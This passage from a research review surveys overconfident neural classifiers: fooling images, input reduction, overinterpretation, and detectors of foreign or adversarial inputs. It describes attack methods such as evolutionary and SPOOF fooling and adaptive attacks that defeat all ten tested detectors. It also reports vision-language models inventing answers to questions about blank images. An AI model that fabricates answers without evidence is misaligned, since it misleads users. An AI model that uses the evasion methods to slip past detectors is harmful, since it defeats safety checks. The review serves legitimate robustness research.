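RBF networks are also hard to train. Each unit responds only to a small neighbourhood, so a slightly shifted or tilted digit can fall outside it, and the network generalises poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every version that could resist attacks had a high error even on its training data. One likely reason is that the exponential flattens quickly with distance. With γ = 1, its slope is 0.74 at a distance of 1 from the stored point, 0.0007 at 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at 5. A training example that starts far from the stored point it should match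 therefore produces almost no gradient for the network to learn from.

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, traced how these networks went out of use. LeNet-5, an early digit classifier, had an RBF output layer, but it needed hand-made target patterns for the characters and a specially scaled activation function to keep the gradients from vanishing. The softmax layer that replaced it trained without such tricks. Habib Zadeh and colleagues brought the RBF layer back with a loss that uses the distances themselves instead of their exponentials. For each training image, the loss is

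d_correct + Σ_wrong max(0, λ − d_j)

where d_j is the distance from the image's learned features to the centre of class j. The first term pulls the features towards the correct centre, and the second pushes them at least λ away from the others. This network reached 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.06% for a softmax network with the same earlier layers. It can also reject any input whose smallest distance exceeds a threshold.

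The RBF network's resistance to attack was less clear than Habib Zadeh and colleagues suggest. They attacked 100 digits, trying to turn each into all nine wrong classes. With a rejection threshold that left accuracy at 98%, a one-step attack succeeded for an average of 0.79 classes per digit on the RBF network, against 1.8 on the softmax network. An iterative attack succeeded for 3.93 classes against 1.03, although its changes were more than three times as large. The RBF network did better on the iterative attack only when noise had been added to its training images. The uniform-confidence theorem does not protect it either, because the network measures distance between learned features, not between images. An unfamiliar image can have features close to one of the centres, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs the network should reject may get through this way.

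### An extra class that wins far away

Other researchers kept the ReLU network and changed only what happens at its output. Adding a class for "none of these" and training it on miscellaneous images is not enough, because the logit of an ordinary extra class is just another affine function in each region. Far from the data, the predicted class is the one whose logit grows fastest, which could just as well be "airplane" as "none of these".

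Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, made the extra logit grow faster than all the others. If G(x) is the list of features in the last hidden layer, an ordinary class has the logit w · G(x) + b. The extra class has

w · G(x)² + b

where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w is positive. For a ReLU network, under a condition much like the one in the original theorem, the extra class then wins far enough out in almost every direction. For other networks they proved only that no original class tends to 100%, which would still allow 99%.

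An example with a single feature g shows where the extra class's protection begins. Two ordinary classes have logits 3g and g, and the extra class has logit 0.1g². At g = 2, the first class has 97.8% confidence. At g = 10, its logit is 30 and the other two are 10, so its confidence is over 99.99%. The extra class's logit doesn't match the first class's until g = 30, and by g = 40 the extra class has nearly all the probability. Before the crossover, confidence in the ordinary class can still rise as it would without the extra class.

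Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 miscellaneous images. They measured the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and, separately, on six sets of more realistic foreign images, including unscaled noise. The table also includes a density method, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the features of a normally trained network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, realistic |
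|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Density of features | 0% | 38.0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Squared extra class | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

The 20% figures are averages over five training runs with an error bar of 20 points, as would happen if the filter failed completely in one run and worked perfectly in the other four. This fits the theory, since chance differences between runs can decide which logit grows fastest. Squaring the features removes that risk but makes no clear difference on the realistic images, where the ordinary extra class does about as well. The good results on those images seem to come from training on miscellaneous images, which the standard network and the density method did not use. The guarantee does not cover images close to the training data, whether foreign or adversarial.

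Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, keeps the logits bounded, so the ReLU result does not apply directly to transformers that use it. Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence, since with two classes, a logit gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

### Averaging over uncertain weights

Normal training gives each weight a single value, even though slightly different values would fit the training data about as well. Networks with these other values make similar predictions near the data, but their predictions can differ far from it. A Bayesian treatment gives the weights a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that treating only the last layer this way is enough to keep a two-class ReLU network's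 confidence from approaching 100% as inputs move away from the data.

They use a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ for the last layer's weights. If φ stands for the features of an input, the usual gap between the logits is μ · φ. Averaging over the weights replaces it, approximately, with

z = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ)

Far from the data, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to the features, so their ratio, z, levels off. Its sign never changes, so the approximation preserves every label and therefore the accuracy. The value z approaches depends on how uncertain the weights are, as a case with one feature and a mean weight of 1 shows.

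| Variance of the weight | Confidence at φ = 2 | Confidence at φ = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single value) | 88.1% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 87.9% | 99.98% | 99.99999% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 82.9% | 83.1% |

With a small variance, the limit is below 100% but not low enough to be useful. A large variance gives a reasonable limit but also lowers confidence near the data, where high confidence may be justified. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the variance to give high confidence on held-out familiar images and low confidence on noise. They obtained the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining because it estimates the spread of the weights from the curvature of the training objective around the trained values.

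On a version of CIFAR-10 reduced to two easily confused classes, the standard network's average confidence on noise multiplied by 100 was 98.9%. Temperature scaling lowered this only to 97.6%, while the last-layer method lowered it to 50.6%, close to the 50% minimum for two classes. The last-layer method also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The theorem covers only two classes, and experiments with more classes had mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on the full CIFAR-10, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% on MNIST. Its AUROC for the MNIST noise was 9.6%, so real digits nearly always got less confidence than the noise did. Kristiadi and colleagues nevertheless write that all their Bayesian methods performed well on far-away inputs. A more elaborate approximation over every layer lowered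 average confidence on the MNIST noise to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 97.3%, but predictions took 21.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

The last-layer method helped little on images from other datasets that were closer to the training data. When the CIFAR-10 network was shown house numbers, the method lowered its average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%. The network also became less confident on CIFAR-10 images, so the two groups were hardly easier to separate. The theorem bounds confidence far from the training data but gives no useful bound near it.

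### Modelling where the data lie

A classifier can also estimate directly whether an input resembles its training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, trained a ReLU network together with two density models, one for familiar images and one for foreign images. The density p_in is high where familiar images are common, and p_out is high where foreign ones are. If q_k is the network's own softmax probability for class k, the combined model gives that class

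( q_k · p_in + (1/K) · p_out ) / ( p_in + p_out )

Suppose the network is 99% confident in one of ten classes. If the familiar density is 1,000 times the foreign one, the combined model is 98.9% confident. Its confidence falls to 54.5% if the two densities are equal, and to 10.1% if the foreign density is 1,000 times larger. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the predicted label does not change.

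Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussian bell curves. During training, Meinke and Hein kept every foreign curve at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Narrow bell curves fall off faster than wide ones, so the foreign density dominates far enough from the data in every direction. They proved that confidence then tends to 1/K, the lowest possible value, and gave a formula for a distance sufficient to bring it within a chosen margin of 1/K. This result is stronger than a limit somewhere below 100%, and it holds for any number of classes. More powerful generative models would describe images better, but their densities can't be controlled as well far from the data, and some assign high density to foreign images.

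The simple densities can also be used to bound the confidence throughout a ball around a given input. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest ball in which the confidence of their ten-class models could never exceed 11%. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search these balls for inputs to which other methods gave high confidence. On CIFAR-10, the plain confidence baseline and ODIN failed every time, because PGD always found an input that scored higher than the median real photograph. The combined model never failed, as the proof guarantees, and its test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the baseline. The comparison favours their method, since they chose the balls for which its guarantee holds, but it shows that low confidence on one noise image is weak evidence of low confidence on nearby ones.

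The guarantee helps less with foreign images that resemble the training data. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and foreign images from CIFAR-100, the combined model had an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 87.3% for the baseline. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be unsure on a large collection of foreign images but has no density model, reached 95.3% when trained on the same collection as the combined model. The improvement over the baseline therefore seems to come from training on foreign images, not from the densities. Where the familiar density is much larger than the foreign density, the combined model's confidence is almost exactly that of the ReLU network, so it can be just as confidently wrong about an adversarial example there.

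## Inputs without recognisable content that receive confident labels

Classifiers can be confident about rubbish examples even when the pixel values have not been scaled far outside the valid range. Researchers have found such examples by searching, drawing random noise, removing content from real inputs, and changing real images heavily while keeping the label. These inputs count as evidence only if the classifier gives them high confidence and people cannot recognise them. Confidence is easy to measure, but only some of the experiments tested whether people could recognise the inputs.

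### Images made by search

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored image at random and mutate it.
2. Run the network on the mutated image.
3. Store the new image for every class in which it gets more confidence than the current best.

The algorithm needs only the network's output probabilities, not its weights or gradients. Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel starts with a random value and mutates separately. In the indirect encoding, a small compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) calculates each pixel's colour from its position. One mutation can change the whole picture, and symmetrical or repeating patterns are common.

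Both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations against a LeNet trained on MNIST. AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to the 86.7% that AlexNet gave to photographs it labelled correctly. The direct encoding reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it produced images classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the classes.

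Many of the CPPN images share features with their class. The "starfish" is orange on a watery blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. People would not name the class unprompted, but they can often see the connection once they know the label. Nguyen and colleagues also erased some of the repeated elements by hand, which lowered the confidence slightly in many images. The search only has to produce features that set a class apart from the others, not a whole object. The directly encoded static is therefore better evidence that a network can be confident without recognisable content, as are the mostly unrecognisable images the team made by following the gradient, which reached 99.99% confidence.

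"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (Nguyen et al., 2015) proposes that this happens because a classifier learns only to separate the classes from one another. It divides the whole space of images among them, so the region it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the part that real starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a high confidence score even if it is far from any real photograph.

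The images also transferred between networks, though less often at extreme confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet from different random starts, an image evolved on one copy got the same top label from the other in 64.4% of cases. Both copies gave that label more than 99% confidence in only 6.1% of cases. When run against the average of three networks with different designs, the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

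Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these attacks on AlexNet and two later networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler attack, also called SPOOF, which starts from a black image. At each step, it sets one colour channel of a randomly chosen pixel to a random value and keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over 1,000 target classes. A query is one run of the network.

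| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The direct encoding did poorly in 2014 mostly because the search was too short. With about six times as many queries, AlexNet's median confidence rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. The newer designs were no harder to fool overall, and the transformer was the easiest to fool with unstructured noise. SPOOF changed only 1.25% to 3.62% of the pixels, so its images are almost entirely black.

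Nearly blank images can also get past filters built to catch out-of-distribution inputs. *In or Out?* (2023) proposes a set of simple synthetic images that any good filter should reject. Some filters mostly passed the test on single-colour images but failed completely on pure black, which a camera with a covered lens would produce.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make networks harder to fool by adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class. They did this 15 times with LeNet, evolving new images against each retrained network. By the last round, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, yet new ones still received a median confidence of 99.15%. Retraining worked much better for AlexNet, where median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% after one round. However, the retrained AlexNet also classified 45 of 70 recognisable CPPN pictures as fooling images, so it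 had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN images rather than the absence of an object.

Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of narrow protection. Retraining ResNet-50 on fooling images cut the median for the direct attack from 79.51% to 2.60%. SPOOF still reached 99.72%, though with three times as many queries as before.

Image-text models have a similar weakness. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger and Kun, 2023) describes single images that get high matching scores from CLIP for many unrelated prompts. Images optimised for a few captions also scored highly on many related captions that were not used in the optimisation.

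### Random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether networks could be fooled without a long search. They generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each pixel, and gave them to several MNIST classifiers. They counted any class probability above 50% as an error. They also ran a similar test with 1,000 noise images on a CIFAR-10 network.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
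|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate yes/no outputs, MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The softmax is only part of the problem. The network in the second row has a separate yes/no output for each class and can reject all ten digits, but it still accepted at least one for 68% of the noise images. Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so the failure does not require depth either. The radial basis function network made no errors because its scores fall as inputs get farther from its stored points.

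A linear classifier with two classes shows why noise alone can receive a confident label. The gap between its logits is w · x, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. If every pixel in x is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the gap has a standard deviation equal to the length of w. If that length is 3, a typical gap is about 3 in either direction, which gives 95% confidence.

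The test was harsh because about two-thirds of the noise values fall outside the 0-to-1 range of MNIST pixels. A typical noise image has a Euclidean length of 28, the same as an all-white image of the same size. The high confidence may therefore be partly due to the noise images' distance from the data, as in the theorem for ReLU networks.

Random noise also reaches only some of the classes. Of the errors made by the maxout network on MNIST, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. The CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly half of its errors "frog" and none of them "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". To get a chosen class i, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to a noise image:

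x + ε · ∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

On CIFAR-10, a single step produced the chosen class with at least 50% confidence in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the classes. "Frog" and "truck" succeeded every time. "Airplane" was the hardest at 24.7%, which means it takes about four attempts on average, each with fresh noise. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that thousands of generations of evolution were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, where there are many classes and a step is more likely to raise the probability of the wrong one. They also argued that the regular patterns in the CPPN images came from the search method and were not needed to fool the network.

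They trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise without harming its accuracy on real digits, but a single fast gradient sign step from a noise image could still fool it. The linear example suggests why. Moving the noise by a distance of 1 along w, only 1/28 of the noise vector's length, shifts the gap by 3, which is one standard deviation of its random variation. Random samples almost never align that closely with w, so training on them does little to prepare the network for inputs found by a search. Later methods instead train on the worst input near each noise image.

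### Cutting words from a question

Searches and random noise both start without any content. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from valid text and removed words until hardly anything remained. Their method, input reduction, relies on a common measure of how important a word is. If f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its original answer y, the importance of word i is the confidence lost by deleting it:

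importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

The algorithm repeatedly deletes the least important word and stops when any further deletion would change the answer. To save time, it estimates every word's importance from one gradient calculation. Feng and colleagues also added a beam search, which explores several orders of deletion in parallel to find the shortest input.

One of their examples comes from SQuAD, a test in which a model must answer a question by selecting words from a passage. In the passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Nikola Tesla money for a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

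In another example, a passage says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The algorithm deleted "Broncos" first, so the question no longer specified a team, but the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer hardly changed, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88.

Feng and colleagues also tested people on 200 questions per task that the model had answered correctly. On SQuAD, human F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 on full questions to 31.72 on reduced ones. The reduction method kept the model's answers the same. People who compared the reduced questions with randomly shortened ones of the same length preferred the reduced ones only 53.7% of the time.

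Results were more mixed on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. After reduction, human accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.66% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 76.2% to 60.6% when it contradicted the first, and hardly at all when it did neither. Some of the SNLI fragments therefore still contained information that people could use.

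Feng and colleagues attribute the confident answers to the training objective, which does not train a model to be unsure about incomplete questions. Overfitting late in training does not seem to be the cause, since input reduction worked about as well on earlier checkpoints. The task probably contributes too. The SQuAD model received the whole passage and had to select an answer from it, so its confident answer to "did" may partly reflect which phrase in the passage people would be most likely to ask about.

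To correct the problem, they fine-tuned each model to be accurate on ordinary examples and unsure about reduced ones. The training maximised

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H( f(y | x̃) )

where x̃ is a reduced example, H is the entropy of the model's output, and λ sets the weight of the second term. They then ran input reduction again on the fine-tuned models.

| Task | Words left, original model | Words left, fine-tuned model | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, fine-tuned model |
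|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41% | 78.03% |
| Questions about images | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61% | 61.54% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71% | 85.72% |

The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Human F1 on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The gains on the other two tasks were much smaller. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions of the same length did not help, just as training on random noise had not protected image classifiers from perturbations made with a gradient step.

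### Masking pixels and whole images

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same idea to photographs. They masked pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss reduced confidence least, until only 5% of a CIFAR-10 image remained, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, in their original colours. A ResNet18 trained on whole images classified 94.76% of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.17% of the full images, and was on average slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people shown 100 such remnants classified 19.2% correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown full CIFAR-10 images.

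Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They argue that the surviving pixels form valid statistical patterns in the benchmark, so the problem isn't merely bad calibration. As evidence, they trained new networks only on the 5% remnants of the training images, and these networks classified 94.96% of the test remnants correctly. When the surviving pixels were a random 5% instead, new networks reached 51.27%.

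The 94.96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test images, too, kept only the pixels that best supported the original network's prediction. That prediction was nearly always right, so the choice of pixels could itself reveal the label to the new network. The result for random pixels doesn't have this problem, and it shows that 51 of them contain enough information to classify about half of the images, five times what guessing would achieve. This supports a more modest version of the claim, that CIFAR-10 contains real patterns that people would struggle to use.

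Networks trained on full images also classified each other's remnants poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained from a different random initialisation reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that many different sets of pixels can support the same label and that each network depends on its own set.

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of an image's pixels to be 90% confident. These pixels were often near the border. For a photograph of a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. Such a background may well predict "pizza" on ImageNet, but it could mislead the network about any other round object on a table.

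An adversarially trained network also overinterpreted its inputs. Averaging several networks helped somewhat, since the average needed more pixels to be confident. Randomly dropping 20% of the pixels during both training and testing also helped somewhat. For ResNet18, this lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about one percentage point but raised it from 75.08% to 80.35% on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones.

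More recent experiments remove the entire image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses "mirage behaviour" for cases where a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question, answers as if it could see an image when there is none. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) blanked the image for nine open-weight models, which declined to answer in 47.8% of 9,000 cases. In another 28.1%, the models made up an answer even though the blank image registered internally and affected their output. Larger models did this more often than smaller ones of the same generation, but the newer Qwen3-VL models declined 93–98% of the time.

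Whether a model declines to answer or guesses may depend heavily on the form of the question. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), five models, including three from the Qwen3 family, could choose an explicit "unknown" option. None chose it when given no image, but the largest Qwen3 model chose it 81% of the time when heavy noise covered the image.

A model can also answer correctly without the image by luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five commercially hosted models, including GPT-5.5, answered correctly with the image removed. The share was 61.0% on multiple-choice questions, where five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 17.5% share on open-ended questions that could not be answered with yes or no, because guessing rarely works on them. These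 figures show that models commit to answers without evidence, but they do not measure how confident the models are.

### Large changes that keep the label

An ordinary adversarial attack makes a small change that alters the label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse, a change so large that people can no longer recognise the image, although the network keeps its original, correct label. He had proposed the idea in 2022. For an image x with label y, the altered image x′ must satisfy

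D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

where D is the Euclidean distance. Here ε_l is the smallest change allowed, whereas an ordinary perturbation budget sets the largest. The attack follows the gradient to lower the loss for the correct label. Whenever the image comes closer to the original than ε_l, it pushes the image back out to that distance.

On CIFAR-10, Borji's ResNet-18 kept the correct label on every image with about 100% confidence, even at a distance of 16, where the pictures looked like coloured noise. He also tested two detectors that use only the network's outputs, the confidence baseline and an energy score that depends on the overall size of the logits. With thresholds set to reject 5% of ordinary images, neither detector flagged any of the altered ones. The expected calibration error was close to zero.

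The design of the attack makes these results almost inevitable. The attack raises confidence directly, and Borji kept only images to which the network still gave their original label, so the network had 100% confidence and 100% accuracy measured against those labels. It is doubtful that a picture of coloured noise still has a correct label.

A third detector measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training classes, and it flagged every altered image. When Borji added that distance to the quantity the attack minimises, detection fell to 0% and at least 99% of the images kept their label. On a vision transformer, the detector flagged only 43–50% of the images even without this change to the attack.

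Adversarial training did not help against the new attack, which succeeded every time on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that classified 45% of images correctly under an ordinary PGD attack. This is understandable, because adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label when an image changes slightly, but never penalises it for keeping that label once the image is unrecognisable.

The evidence that people cannot recognise the images is thin. Borji's pilot had five participants, who made 260 usable judgements.

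| Distance from original | People, altered images | People, random noise of equal size | Second network, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 64% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 48.5% |

The 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12. The drop is still large enough to suggest that people stop recognising the object while the network continues to give it the same label. The pilot was too small to show whether people find the altered images easier or harder to recognise than photographs with the same amount of random noise.

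For most of his other comparisons, Borji used machines in place of human judges, such as VGG-11, the second network in the table. It got 48.5% right at a distance of 16, far more than the people did, so it is a poor substitute for them. Its score also depends on how well the attack transfers from one network to another, which is separate from whether the image is recognisable.

CLIP, another stand-in, gave conflicting results on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 it recognised the altered images more often than equally noisy ones (66% against 17% at a distance of 8). On a ten-class subset of ImageNet it recognised them less often (33% against 61% at the largest distance). On MNIST, the second network still recognised 94% of the altered digits at the largest distance, so the attack may not produce rubbish examples there.

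## Whether adversarial examples can be detected as off-distribution inputs

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and a detector can measure their departure from it in a way that an attacker cannot evade, the detector should catch them along with other unfamiliar inputs, such as static and house numbers. The classifier itself would then not need to be robust.

### What the detectors measure

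The confidence baseline, also called maximum softmax probability, depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy score depends on their overall level. With the sign chosen so that a higher score means a more familiar input, it is

S(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logits (14, 11, 10) have an energy score S(x) of 14.07 and the logits (−6, −9, −10) have a score of −5.93, although both give a confidence of 93.6%. A threshold on the energy score can therefore reject an input that has little evidence for any class. But when one logit is far above the others, S(x) nearly equals that logit, so an attack that raises the logit of a wrong class also raises the score.

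The Mahalanobis detector uses the features in a hidden layer. If h is the feature vector of the input, μ_c the average for training images of class c, and Σ the covariance of the features within the classes, the squared distance is

d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where training images hardly vary. A shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but half of one where the standard deviation is 1. A fuller version takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers, with weights learned from examples of unwanted inputs. These weights may not work for other inputs. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested the detector on a vision transformer, using photographs of places as the off-distribution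 images. The AUROC was 99% when the weights were learned from similar photographs, but 3% when they were learned from house numbers.

The fourth type is a generative model, which learns the probability density of the training images and flags any input whose density is low.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested the first three types on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary test images from foreign images and from images attacked with PGD. The attack targeted the classifier but not the detectors.

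| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | PGD, ε = 2/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 89.0% | 85.3% | 37.0% | 2.3% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 85.3% | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.9% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 87.5% |

All three methods detect images of house numbers about equally well. On attacked images, confidence and energy do worse than guessing, because PGD raises the quantities they measure. A method's performance on images from other datasets is therefore a poor guide to its performance on adversarial images.

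### Why density is not a simple fix

Density models can fail badly as a test of whether an input is familiar, though they seem the most direct one because they estimate an input's likelihood instead of assigning it a class. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A threshold on likelihood would therefore reject the familiar images first.

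In many dimensions, a point can have a high probability density without being a typical sample. For example, if a Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of its samples lie about 55 from the centre, because there is so little volume closer in. A point half as far out has a log-density 1,152 higher, but the Gaussian would almost never produce a sample that close to the centre. Inputs that vary less than the training data can have a high density in the same way. House-number pictures tend to be smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, which may raise their density under a model trained on CIFAR-10.

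More training would not necessarily help. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that in constant-volume versions of a design called Glow, the reversal would persist whatever the parameter values. They suggest that their models captured low-level statistics of the images more than their content. They also point to other measures and training procedures that let generative models detect foreign inputs. Meinke and Hein's classifier, for example, compares a density for familiar inputs with one for foreign inputs instead of relying on a single likelihood.

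### Evidence that adversarial examples leave the manifold

Density models are nevertheless sensitive to small perturbations. In *PixelDefend* (2017), Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. They turned its output into a statistical test by ranking an input among N training images:

p = (1 + number of training images with no higher density) / (N + 1)

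If 49 of 50,000 training images score as low as the input, p is 0.1%, and the input is probably not from the training distribution. Attacked images had such low p-values that Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie outside this distribution. They also made the attacks less effective by moving attacked images back towards high-density regions before classifying them. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their explanation as covariate shift, in which the classifier errs because the attack has moved the image into a region where training images are improbable.

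Song and colleagues found that PixelCNN detects perturbations that lower an input's density much more easily than ones that raise it. Their result describes the density of inputs produced by common attacks, but an attacker who knows about the test can look for a perturbation that keeps the density high.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz et al., 2018) compared ordinary adversarial examples with ones found by searching only along an approximation of the manifold. The ordinary examples left the manifold, as the hypothesis predicts, but the restricted search also found examples that fooled the network. Stutz and colleagues describe robustness to these on-manifold examples as essentially generalisation. Each one is a plausible image that the network misclassifies, and it differs from an ordinary mistake only in being found by deliberate search, so even a perfect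 detector of off-manifold inputs would miss it.

### Errors on the manifold itself

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural images lies, so a misclassified image that appears to be on it could be slightly off it. Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) by using a task whose manifold is known, in which the classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point comes from. According to *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), the spheres had radii of 1.0 and 1.3, and one of the trained networks made no errors on 20 million random points.

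A search could still find errors exactly on a sphere. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) adds that the network was confident in these errors and that they appeared when the space had more than about 60 dimensions. No density detector could flag them, because the data are uniform on each sphere, so the misclassified points are exactly as probable as any others. Rejecting them would also be wrong, because each is a valid member of its class.

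Gilmer and colleagues proved that a very low error rate does not keep errors far away. Of all regions with a given share of the sphere's area, a round cap is the one that stays farthest from the other points on average. If the errors make up a share μ of the unit sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

z / √n

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in 20 million raises the limit only to 0.24, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The networks came close to this limit, so they could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

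The spheres example proves that confident errors can occur on the manifold, but not that most adversarial images lie on it. Its geometric argument requires a manifold with many dimensions, but Salvatore and colleagues estimated that real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 dimensions. With so few dimensions, errors can be rare without being close to most images.

### Ten detectors against attackers who know them

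Whatever the geometry, a detector has to work on the adversarial examples that an attacker chooses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors at three levels of attacker knowledge. The first attacker does not know that there is a detector. The second knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but not its parameters. The third knows everything and runs an adaptive attack. Its basic form is to minimise

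‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′) )

where the first term keeps the change small, ℓ is high until the classifier gives the wrong label, and ℓ_det is high until the detector accepts the image. The constant c sets the balance.

Because earlier tests had used weak attacks, the designers of six of the ten detectors had greatly overestimated how well they worked, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten.

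| Detector | Unaware attacker | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples, MNIST | Detects 98.5% | Every attack succeeds, with changes 10% larger |
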